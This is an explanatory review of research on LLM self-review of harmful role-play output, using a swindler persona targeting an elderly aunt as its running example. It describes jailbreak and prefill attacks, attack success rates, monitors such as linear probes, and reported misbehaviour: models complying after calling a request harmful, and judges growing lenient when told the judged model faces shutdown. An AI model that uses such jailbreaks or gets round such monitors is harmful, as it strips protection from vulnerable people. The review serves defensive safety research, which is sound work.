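*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote later replies in real chatbot conversations with less of the conversation history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers that an automated judge rated as good as, or better than, those written with the full history. Deleting the whole conversation made answers much worse.

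They also looked for what they call context pollution, in which an earlier reply distorts a later one. An automated judge found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. Most often, the model continued the content or style of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, to reflect on a piece of code, and it wrote another version of the code. An in-character review could fail similarly if the user asked for a judgement on the swindler's plan and the model wrote more of the plan.

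Huang and colleagues tested whether long contexts were to blame by replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. When they did this for the 96 replies in the three most common categories, the judge no longer found pollution in any of them. Length alone seems an unlikely cause. This is limited evidence, though, because unrelated text can't pass on a false fact or a faulty line of code that it doesn't contain, and some of the flagged replies might have come out clean on any second attempt.

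In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". The model had not written the filler, which was gibberish placed where its replies would have been. At least in this case, that placement was enough for the model to claim the text as its own.

### A weaker result for new conversations

If having the same conversation history distorts a review, a reviewer in a new conversation should do better. Song tested this on 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors the reviewer found.

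| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, the work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, the work and the original prompt | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review after a first | 21.7% |

Only the second review in the same session was reliably worse than the review in a new session. The other differences could be due to chance. In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that review in a new session had a clear advantage over a single review in the same session, but withdrew the claim after excluding one run whose records might not have been unedited model output. The remaining records are also unverified, so the study is weak evidence either way.

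There is also reason to expect a small effect here, because Song planted the errors after the model had written the text, and Khullar and colleagues often found little leniency towards work from another source. Supplying the original prompt didn't help the reviewer in this experiment, but it might help with the swindler's advice, which can conceal its purpose in a way that a technical tutorial doesn't.

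### Whether a character claims the text

A model is usually most lenient towards text that it wrote itself, so something in the text seems to matter as well as its position in the conversation. Although the same model wrote the swindler's advice, it may have done so in a voice that the Assistant never uses, so it is unclear whether the swindler persona or the Assistant would recognise the text as its own.

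Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested this kind of recognition on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, among them a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then read the summaries as each of those personas and as the plain Assistant, which makes 23 readers, and answered whether it or someone else had written them. The result is a matrix,

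Ev(g; e) = P(the model answers "Me" as persona e, given text it wrote as persona g).

| Reader | Writer | Probability of claiming the text |
|---|---|---|
| Each persona | Itself | 0.78 on average |
| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |

Characters generally claimed their own text. The Assistant claimed its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and it claimed the librarian's just as readily. It almost never claimed the pirate's, although the same model had written them too.

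The personas fell roughly into two groups. The Assistant, librarian, professor and other plain speakers tended to claim one another's summaries as their own. The pirate, dragon, wizard and other theatrical characters often did the same within their group, but personas rarely claimed summaries from the other group. Within the theatrical group, one character could claim another's summaries more often than the reverse, as happened with the pirate and the dragon.

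### Entropy as a sign of authorship

The model's uncertainty while reading gives some indication of how it tells these texts apart. At each token, it assigns a probability p_v to every possible next token v, and the entropy of that distribution is

H = −Σ p_v log p_v.

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one next token, about 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two, and about 2.3 when it splits it evenly among ten.

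G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models have three to four times lower entropy on text they are generating themselves than on text from elsewhere. When five models read one another's answers to the same prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion. It was also absent in a model without post-training.

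Llama 3.1 70B then wrote text under one persona and read it under the same persona or a different one. Entropy was lower when the two personas matched, meaning that the model read a pirate's text with more confidence as a pirate. Entropy was lowest, and confidence highest, when both personas were the default Assistant.

In the authorship experiment, G. used the difference between two readings of the same text,

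ΔH = H(the Assistant reading p's text) − H(p reading p's text).

The larger this gap was, the less likely the Assistant was to claim the text, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 personas. For theatrical readers, a different comparison predicted claims better. The pirate persona tended to claim text on which its entropy was lower than the Assistant's would be, regardless of who wrote the text. That might explain why it claimed the dragon's summaries. G. suggests that the model is comparing two hypotheses about who wrote the text, with the Assistant as the standard alternative, but calls this speculative.

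The model can't rely on entropy alone. Its entropy is very low on famous passages it has memorised, yet it correctly denies having written them. G. and Lindsey also found that when a model reports that someone has prefilled its reply, it uses a different mechanism from the one that lowers its entropy. Low entropy is a useful sign of authorship for researchers, but a model can show it on text that it wouldn't claim to have written.

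### What this predicts for the swindler

These findings suggest that a fresh Assistant reading advice written in the voice of a vivid character, such as a flamboyant swindler, should deny having written it and judge it without favour. The swindler, asked in the original conversation, should regard the advice as his own and be lenient towards it for that reason, in addition to any leniency that comes from his values. This is an inference, because none of these studies had a character judge its own harmful output.

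The claim about the Assistant in a new conversation is better supported. Khullar and colleagues found little systematic leniency when models rated their own patches in a new conversation, compared with patches by other models. The Assistant's review there should therefore be fair whether or not it recognises the text as its own.

The part about the swindler assumes that a model that claims a text as its own will also judge it leniently, which may not be true. Telling a model that it wrote a patch hardly changed its rating. Models were lenient when the text appeared in their own turn and, in most tasks, when they had actually written it. Both conditions hold for a swindler reviewing his own advice, but no one has measured leniency in such a character.

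A stepped-out review is harder to predict because the cues conflict. The advice is still in an assistant turn, but it isn't in the Assistant's voice, and the model is now supposed to be reviewing it as the Assistant. If the model uses position to decide whether the advice is its own, as GPT-5.2 did when it apologised for the filler, it should be as lenient as usual. If it uses voice, it may treat the advice as someone else's and could even be harsher than a fresh reviewer, as most models were with the essays.

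Results from one-sentence news summaries may also be a poor guide to a page of criminal advice. When G. gave Llama a pirate captain's reply under an ordinary assistant prompt, the text was at first much more surprising to the model than under the pirate prompt, but the difference shrank over the next several dozen tokens. A long speech in character may therefore be less surprising to the model by the end than at the beginning.

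All of this concerns a character's voice, which need not match his morals. A swindler can write like a pirate or like a bank clerk. The advice to become the one person the aunt relies on and to handle her bank letters is in plain, helpful prose, much closer to the librarian's style than to the pirate's. Even after dropping the role, a model might recognise that prose as its own and judge it too leniently. If so, a businesslike swindler's output would be harder to review in the same conversation than a theatrical one's.

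## Bringing recognition back without leaving the conversation

A new conversation isn't always an option. A coding agent partway through a job needs its history, and someone writing a crime story may want the model to judge the swindler's advice honestly and then write the next chapter. To improve a model's judgement while the harmful text stays in the context, researchers have asked the model about its answer, restarted its turn in the middle of the answer, and trained it to refuse in the character's voice.

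### Asking whether the answer was harmful

Wang and colleagues' theorem on self-correction takes the critic's scores as given, but in a separate experiment they had the model act as its own critic. They sent 100 harmful requests, each with a jailbreak attached, to Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B. After the model answered, they asked in the same conversation, "Isn't this a harmful, offensive, illegal, or improper response that you should not provide?" After it replied, they sent the original request again, jailbreak included, and counted only the new answer. In another version, they didn't repeat the request but told the model to refine its answer based on its own examination.

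They used two attacks. GCG adds a string of characters that an algorithm has optimised to produce compliance, and AutoDAN wraps the request in a long, readable prompt. The table gives the attack success rates for Vicuna with up to three rounds of checking, and it includes two variants of GCG.

| After the first answer | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% and 90% | 91% |
| Check, then the same request again | 2% and 0% | 88% |
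| Check, then an instruction to refine the answer | 1% and 0% | 29% |

On Llama 2, the attacks succeeded 12% to 41% of the time without a check and never with either version of it.

Wang and colleagues report that the models' verdicts were close to 100% accurate. If that was also true under AutoDAN, Vicuna correctly classified its answer as harmful and then usually gave another harmful answer. In their explanation, AutoDAN prompts can include instructions to ignore earlier ones, so repeating the prompt cancels the effect of the check. A user who gets a correct verdict on the swindler's advice and then repeats the role-play request may bring back the swindler persona.

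The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the question's wording favours a "yes", every request in the test was harmful, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models condemned a harmless answer. In three sample exchanges in their appendix, the model correctly refused a harmful request, but when asked whether its response was harmful, it agreed and condemned what the user had wanted. It was apparently judging the topic rather than its own reply. The leading wording may not matter much, though, because a neutral version of the question was almost as effective a defence.

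With one round of checking, the refining version took only 5% longer than answering with no defence, whereas checking and then repeating the request took almost four times as long. A model can't write an answer, review it and rewrite it in 5% more time, so Wang and colleagues probably used stored checks of answers to other requests, a shortcut they describe in the same paper. If so, the fall to 29% is partly due to the model reading examples of checking.

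### The same question after a harmful opening

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) examined a similar question in *Any-Depth Alignment*, as a baseline for their method. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave other models the same requests and prefilled their responses with the start of one of these answers, so each model appeared to be partway through a harmful reply.

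After a 500-token prefill, Gemma 2 9B refused to go on in 0% to 1.3% of cases across four datasets of requests. Asking it whether its previous response was harmful raised the rate to between 95.0% and 99.2%.

The words "previous response" suggest that the question came in the same conversation, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how the messages were arranged. If they pasted the text into a new prompt, the result is evidence about fresh-context review instead. The text also came from another model, and Khullar and colleagues found that models often judge their own work much more leniently than work from elsewhere. The figures are therefore probably optimistic for a model reviewing advice it wrote itself.

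The question was ineffective with reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to those models needing to write at length before they produce a good answer. If so, the problem may be the format of the check, and a model with more room to reason might do better.

### Why a model carries on once it has started

A prefill works so well because safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the pre-trained models they came from. At each token of a harmful answer, they measured how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

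The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pre-trained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. That rate fell to 2.1% when researchers started its replies with an apology and a refusal.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. The people who write them would find it unnatural to write an answer that starts helping with a crime and then refuses, so a model is trained on few answers that stop partway. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that later positions in an answer keep some of the pre-trained model's preferences, which they attribute to a weak training signal at those positions.

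Qi and colleagues' remedy, which Zhang and colleagues call deep alignment, trains the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This helps, but a version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way still refused only 47.0% to 61.3% of the time after a 500-token prefill.

A model halfway through writing the swindler's advice is in a similar position. It learned to refuse at the start of a turn, and it won't reach that point again until its next turn.

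### Restarting the assistant's turn

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, creates such a point in the middle of an answer by reinserting the assistant header.

In the rethinking version, the software pauses at intervals (every 100 tokens, for example) and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It adds the header to the copy and, without asking the model a question, lets it write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and ends the answer. Otherwise it throws the copy away and the answer continues.

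The other version doesn't wait for the model to write anything. It inserts the header, takes the activation h at one of the header's tokens, and calculates

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Researchers call this kind of classifier a linear probe. Zhang and colleagues fitted w and b to about 30,000 harmful and harmless answers, taking a reading every 25 tokens. On other answers from the same sources, the probe was right more than 99.5% of the time. Probes that used the last ordinary token of the answer did consistently worse.

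The table compares the methods on Gemma 2 9B. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

| Method | Refused after a 500-token harmful prefill | Refused on seven ordinary benchmarks | Refused on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0–1.3% | 0–1.5% | 14.0% |
| Deep alignment | 47.0–61.3% | 0–2.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model | 95.0–99.2% | 0.1–3.4% | 20.6% |
| Header, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 0–0.6% | 6.2% |
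| Header, linear probe | 99.7–100% | 0–1.8% | 0.4% |

In the last three rows, the two right-hand columns count only what the check flagged. The probe can therefore score lower than no defence, and its 0.4% may be in addition to the refusals Gemma already makes. Asking is effective but raises more false alarms than either header method, which fits how readily Wang and colleagues' models condemned their own refusals.

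The probe's results stayed near 100% for every open model at every prefill length up to 2,500 tokens. The rethinking version exceeded 95% on most models with strong safety training but did worse on others, such as a small DeepSeek reasoning model. There the model still encoded recognition of the harm, which the probe detected at the header, but it often failed to refuse.

Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, refused only about 0% to 15% of the time after long prefills. Rethinking restored the refusal rate to at least 90% on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues couldn't use the probe because Anthropic's interface doesn't expose activations. They also had to approximate the header by adding another assistant message after the prefill. This message contained the word "assistant" because the interface rejects empty messages.

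Zhang and colleagues detected refusals after a prefill by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", but an answer that opens that way can still turn harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined this in a model after harmful fine-tuning. The model still produced harmful text for 52 of the 68 requests where its initial preference for refusing was fairly strong. Any-Depth Alignment avoids the problem in practice by stopping at the refusal, so its results can't show whether the model would have kept refusing.

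### What the header does

Zhang and colleagues think the header works because safety training has repeatedly taught the model to refuse straight after it, so the header's tokens come to aggregate evidence of harm from the preceding text. In one example from Gemma 2, internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive while the model processed a harmful answer but spiked when the header appeared. A probe got a much clearer signal from even a single header token than from a line break.

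A simpler explanation is that interrupting the model lets it start again, so it may refuse the request as it would have at the beginning instead of finishing a harmful sentence. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to complete a sentence first, and that refusals are more likely after it has ended.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) provides evidence for both explanations. A model under a prefill attack refused at most 7% of harmful requests. Restoring the internal harm signal over the first half of the response raised the refusal rate to 42%, so the signal itself matters. Replacing the entire activation where the response begins raised the rate to 100%, but an activation from the end of any prompt had the same effect, so this replacement seems to have worked just by interrupting the answer.

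Interruption can't explain all of Zhang and colleagues' results, however. Llama 3.1 8B's header activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of an answer but separated as the answer grew longer. The model must therefore have been detecting harm in the answer as well as in the request, as a reviewer must.

Some of the benefit of ordinary self-critique may come from the new header alone, because a review in a later turn already begins with one. On Gemma, the bare header had most of the effect that the question did.

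### Judging text the model wrote under attack

The harmful answers used to train the probe came from the same fine-tuned GPT model as the prefills, so the probe could have learned to detect that model's style as well as the harm. Another set of tests avoids this problem because the models wrote the harmful text themselves, in response to jailbreak prompts that stayed in the context.

Zhang and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench and four attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. The last two reword the request. They ran a check every 25 tokens and counted an attack as successful only if every check missed it. The table gives the average success rate across the four attacks.

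| Model | No defence | Asking the model | Header, rethinking | Header, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The probe did well on every model, so it can't have been relying on the GPT model's style alone. Asking worked almost perfectly on three models and poorly on the other two, which were also the easiest to jailbreak. These two may have had weaker safety training. Or, if the question came in the same conversation, the jailbreak may have influenced the verdict as well as the answer, as the inheritance argument predicts for a persona.

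When asked about its own answer, Qwen2.5 missed 62.5% of the attacks. The probe missed only 5.0%, so the model's activations evidently distinguished harmful answers that it didn't call harmful. The bare header did better than the question, so at least one model was more likely to refuse than to acknowledge that it should have refused. The villains in MD-Trace mostly did the opposite, stating the harm and then complying.

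These results also depend on repetition. A 500-token answer gets 20 checks, and one alarm is enough to stop it, whereas a user who asks the swindler once, after he has finished, has only one chance of a sound verdict.

Ordinary fine-tuning can undermine the method. After 1,000 steps of harmless instruction tuning, the probe on Gemma 2 9B still caught more than 99% of harmful answers that began with a 100-token prefill. But AutoDAN's success rate against the probe rose from 2% before tuning to between 38% and 50% after only 500 steps, depending on how the researchers ran the probe.

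### When the new turn is still the swindler's

In the prefill tests, the models received a plain harmful request with no persona instruction. The Assistant was still the expected speaker, and the harmful text was an interruption of its turn. Restarting the turn gave the model a chance to answer as the Assistant. (The jailbreak prompts in the other tests may sometimes have assigned a role, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often.)

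In the aunt's case, the user has said that the assistant's turns belong to a swindler, so a new header may start another of his speeches. Any-Depth Alignment also relies on the signal at the header, where Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakened that signal most.

But they measured the header before the answer. A header inserted later follows several hundred tokens of harmful advice, which should add to the evidence of harm. Role-play may also move the signal to a different direction without destroying it. A probe trained on role-play conversations might then find a signal that the existing one misses. Running the probe on the swindler's answer, with the persona instruction still in place, would show whether the signal is still there.

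Qin and colleagues used a system message to tell Llama 3.1 8B, while it was playing a persona, to notice any moral justification in its thoughts, refute it and then give a safe answer in character. The attack success rate fell from 44.3% to 35.5%. Another method, SafePath, starts the reasoning trace with a short reminder to think about safety. With SafePath, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B rose from 25.8% to 33.0%.

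These instructions came before the answer, so they tested prevention rather than review. Still, the improvement was much smaller than in most of the tests without a persona. An instruction to judge soundly seems to have less effect when the model is also told to be someone else.

### Teaching the character to refuse

Qin and colleagues' own defence, MD-Shield, trains the model to judge a request soundly and then refuse for a reason the character might give, rather than return to the Assistant persona.

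The training teaches the model to sort requests into four groups by their likely effect outside the story. The model goes along with "fictional only" requests, such as a magic spell in a fantasy, and refuses "real-world actionable" ones, such as instructions for a cyberattack. For "soft harm", it offers a better alternative. In Qin and colleagues' example, the fictional assassin Celaena Sardothien declines to write a defamatory letter and suggests confronting the person lawfully, with evidence. The fourth group, "dual use", covers requests with both harmful and legitimate uses.

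When the model refuses, it can't mention being an AI or cite a safety policy. Qin and colleagues suggest that a thief might refuse out of professional pride and a villain because petty crime is beneath him. The swindler could say that robbing old women is work for amateurs.

Qin and colleagues took cases in which a model had complied with a harmful request in character and used GPT-4 to rewrite them as refusals in character. Each refusal follows a new reasoning trace that covers the character's impulse to comply, the real harm, and the point that loyalty to the role is no excuse. The researchers removed preachy and repetitive examples, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the remaining 180, along with some harmless role-play to preserve its ordinary conversational ability.

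The next table compares the result with the original model and with RealSafe-R1, which other researchers trained on 15,000 examples of safety reasoning. Each cell gives the attack success rate and, where Qin and colleagues measured it, a score from 0 to 1 for fidelity to the role.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | With MD-Shield | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Trace, new requests | 25.8% / 0.95 | 8.6% / 0.98 | 5.0% / 0.93 |
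| MD-Trace, new characters | 7.8% / 0.97 | 4.4% / 0.94 | 3.3% / 0.94 |
| Persuasive requests | 40.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 14.2% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| SORRY-Bench, role-play | 6.6% / 0.92 | 2.3% / 0.91 | 5.2% / 0.70 |

MD-Shield made the model safer in all five tests, and the model mostly stayed in character. RealSafe-R1 was safer than MD-Shield in four of those tests and stayed in character about as well on MD-Trace. MD-Shield's advantage in staying in character appears mainly on SORRY-Bench, a separate benchmark. For new characters, the improvement is only 3.4 percentage points. With 16 characters and five requests each, that would be about three answers, too few to show that the training works for characters it didn't include.

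The results still weaken one assumption behind the inheritance argument, that a model has to leave a bad character to act on good judgement. After training, the model could apparently reason about real harm in its trace and refuse in a thief's voice. The judgement seems to come from the model playing the thief rather than from the thief's own character.

It is less clear whether such a model would be a good critic of what it had already written. MD-Shield's training covers the decision to refuse. Qin and colleagues tested it on single requests, and they say that long conversations, which might gradually influence the model, remain untested. Nobody placed harmful advice in the character's earlier turn and asked him about it. The ban on stepping out of the role could even make his verdict less useful. If the swindler calls the plan for the aunt's savings amateur work, he has rejected it without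 telling the user that it would hurt her.

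## Handing the review to a separate critic

A model that has learned to refuse in character may still reject a plan without telling the user whom it would hurt. To get a plain verdict, a developer can have the software send the finished answer to a critic outside the role-play and show it to the user only if the critic approves. The critic may be a different model or the same model in a new conversation.

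Phute, Helbling and colleagues tested an early version of this idea in *LLM Self Defense* (2023). Their critic reads an answer without the prompt and judges whether it contains harmful content. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, both now obsolete, and had each model judge its own answers and the other's. To get harmful answers from GPT-3.5, they presented requests as fictional, hypothetical or for a good purpose, so this half of the test partly resembles role-play.

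| Critic | Author of the answers | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 38% |

GPT-3.5 classified 49 of its 50 harmful answers as harmful when it was shown them without the story that had produced them. Llama 2 was better at identifying harmful text than harmless text. The figures in the table come from prompts that asked whether the answer was harmful after presenting it. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers as harmful, including one about opening a spreadsheet.

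The harmful answers were also easy to recognise. For Llama 2, the researchers hand-picked explicitly harmful ones. The swindler's advice about phone calls and bank letters would be a harder test.

### The request, the answer or both

In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied what the critic reads. They added a string of characters optimised by the GCG attack to the end of each of 100 harmful requests, then gave the requests to Vicuna-7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2. Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and GPT-4 then acted as critics.

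| What the critic read | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| No critic | 45–95% |
| The request | 0–1% |
| The answer | 0–15% |
| The request and the answer | 1–11% |

Critics seem to do best when they read only the request, and this also takes the least computation, since the software can stop a bad request before any model answers it. But the critics may have been reacting to the odd string of characters. When the researchers attached such a string to harmless requests, GPT-4 rejected 68% of them and the other three critics rejected them all.

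The string doesn't normally appear in the answer, so the answer-only results are better evidence that the critics recognised harm. Some of the critics' apparent misses may have been correct, because Brown and colleagues counted any reply to a harmful request as harmful if it contained no refusal words. A critic that approved a harmless, rambling reply would have been counted as missing an attack.

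For role-play, the best compromise still seems to be showing the critic both the answer and the request, with the persona instructions removed. Attackers sometimes succeed in fooling the critic too, but in Brown and colleagues' tests, a model with this kind of critic was still harder to attack than one without.

### Does the critic need to be a different model?

A new copy of the model that wrote the answer has the same gaps in its knowledge, so a different model might catch more. These two studies give little evidence that it does. When Brown and colleagues showed the critics only the answers, Vicuna let through none of its own harmful ones, while the other three critics let through 4% to 9% of them. Khullar and colleagues likewise found that models show little favour to their own work in a new conversation. But Vicuna may simply be strict, since it rejected 91% of harmless requests that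 ended in an untrained string of characters, while Llama 3 and GPT-4 accepted every such request.

A specialised critic isn't necessarily better than a general one. Llama Guard 2 is a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned to recognise unsafe text. When it read both the request and Vicuna's answer, 21% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1% for ordinary Llama 3.

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared self-critique with cross-critique, in which a model reviews solutions from other sources. The tasks were mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, not safety judgements. The critic had to review a solution and then correct it, and the researchers scored the corrected answer. Half of the solutions supplied for cross-critique were right.

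| Model | Accuracy when solving the problems | After reviewing its own solutions | After reviewing the supplied solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique made five of the six models less accurate, while cross-critique improved the supplied solutions by 5 to 16 percentage points. These results don't clearly favour outside review, because the supplied solutions were only 50% correct and left more to fix than the models' own. GPT-4o was still less accurate after reviewing them than when it solved the problems itself.

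The same difficulty affects the number of corrections. In self-critique, most models typically corrected wrong solutions on fewer than 5% of a task's problems, compared with 30% to 45% in cross-critique on the easier tasks. But GPT-4o had already solved 94.9% of GSM8K, one of those easier tasks, so in self-critique it could have corrected at most 5.1%. The solutions supplied for cross-critique also included some by two of the critics, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, so those two sometimes reviewed their own work.

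Even a clear result in mathematics might not apply to a model playing a swindler. A model that can't solve a problem may not be able to correct a wrong solution in a new conversation either. But most models can recognise a plan to rob an old woman if they stop playing the swindler, and starting a new conversation ends the role-play without changing the model.

### A critic with a character of its own

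So far the character has been a source of error, but Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, used characters to make reviews stricter. They told the author model that it was a helpful assistant and, privately, also a mother and a school principal. Separate critics then judged its answer, one as a mother and one as a principal. Each critic received little more than the name of its role and an instruction to judge by that role's values and professional ethics. It had to either agree with the answer or disagree and suggest an improvement. The author model could revise its answer up to twice.

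The comparison system replaced the roles with a list of safety principles and was also tested with and without critics. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak.

| Model | No defence | Principles | Principles and critic | Roles | Roles and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4 | 53.2 | 32.0 | 59.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.4 | 50.2 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 11.0 |
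| Qwen3-8B | 73.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 35.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9 | 27.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8 | 19.8 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 3.0 |

The roles did better than the principles on only two of the five models without critics, but on all five with critics, usually by a wide margin. The roles therefore seem to help more with judging an answer than with writing one.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by saying that a good answer depends on both values and a reading of the situation. A list of principles supplies only the values, while a role supplies both. A rule against fraud doesn't mention phone calls, but someone thinking as a mother might notice that the swindler's advice cuts a vulnerable woman off from her sister.

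They also prove that a role can beat a list of principles, but the proof assumes that some role supplies exactly the right v and c. Given that assumption, the role is almost certain to do better, and the proof doesn't show that "mother" is such a role. The researchers found "mother" by testing a pool of candidates on SafeEdit, another safety benchmark. It did better than the vaguer "parent". It also did slightly better than letting Qwen3-8B choose a role for each request, because the model tended to pick sensible-sounding roles such as content moderator.

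The critics helped less on SafeEdit. Adding them to plain Qwen3-8B improved its score by 16%, but it still scored well below the 79.5% it reached with the role instructions and no critics. With both the instructions and the critics, it reached 87.0%, compared with 85.5% for principles and a critic. The large advantage on WildJailbreak may therefore depend on the kind of attack.

Qin and colleagues' results on compliance suggested that a model playing Superman should judge more strictly than the Assistant. The results for the mother and the principal are consistent with this. A persona can evidently improve or worsen a model's judgement, depending on whose values come with the role. The user chooses the values in the swindler's case, and the developer chooses them here. Zhou and colleagues also tried adding harmful traits to the role descriptions. The model they tested detected all the openly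 malicious changes but missed three of the subtler ones.

It is less clear that these critics have good judgement, because a critic that rejects more of everything will also reduce the number of unsafe answers. Qwen3-8B kept nearly the same average score on general tests of knowledge and reasoning (54.6, against 55.1 without the defence), but those tests don't measure whether a critic playing a mother would let a novelist write a convincing villain.

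### What can sway an outside judge

A critic outside the swindler's conversation can still be influenced by its own prompt. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what would happen to the model that had supposedly written the answers, although this doesn't affect whether an answer is harmful. In one version, low scores would lead to retraining, and in another, to permanent shutdown. In a third, high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

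Three judges read the same 1,520 answers with each of these messages and with none. For the answers to HarmBench requests, the next table gives the percentage that each judge labelled unsafe without a message, and the largest fall, in percentage points, that any message produced.

| Judge | Clearly harmful answers | Largest fall | Borderline answers | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.0% | 4.0 | 38.7% | 6.0 |
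| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 73.5% | 3.7 | 33.1% | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.7% | 5.3 | 38.7% | 7.3 |

Depending on the message, the share of clearly harmful answers that Qwen2.5-72B caught changed by 1.3 to 4.0 points. The choice of judge mattered far more, since DeepSeek-R1 caught 22.5 points fewer than Qwen with no message. The message had a larger effect on borderline answers, as one would expect when a judge is already unsure. The swindler's plan might be borderline to a critic that reads only the advice but clearly harmful to one that also knows the request.

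The leniency that Gupta and colleagues call systematic is smaller and less regular than their summary suggests. They report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points across two sets of safety questions, but averaging the individual shifts in their full results gives 0.3 to 2.6 points. The message about release to millions produced the 9.8-point fall, but it made the same judge 2.4 points stricter on borderline answers from the other set, WildGuard.

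A keyword search of 4,560 DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces found no mention of the consequences, whereas models playing villains in MD-Trace usually wrote down their excuse for complying. If a critic's verdict can shift without its trace mentioning the cause, reading the trace won't reliably reveal an irrelevant influence. Repeating the review without the suspect sentence is a better check.

These messages were about what would happen to the model being judged. That is very different from a story about a swindler, so the experiment doesn't show how much a pasted role-play would influence a judge.

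### Judges that keep to their own rules

A critic can also be too hard to influence. For example, a crime fiction publisher might want a critic that allows threats in dialogue but blocks working instructions for fraud. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges would follow rules like these. Most of their tests used users' requests, but they report a similar pattern for models' answers.

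They divide a judgement into two steps,

f(x | s) = g(h(x), s),

where x is the text and s is the safety policy. In the step h, the judge works out what the text means and how serious it is. In the step g, it applies the policy to that reading.

New information can improve h. Hired annotators wrote 194 requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations made no notable difference. In a multilingual set, where the judges probably already knew most of the terms, explanations gave no consistent benefit.

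The judges were much worse at changing g. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject counted as unsafe. In the multilingual set, a judge that followed these policies would have changed more than 15% of its verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average.

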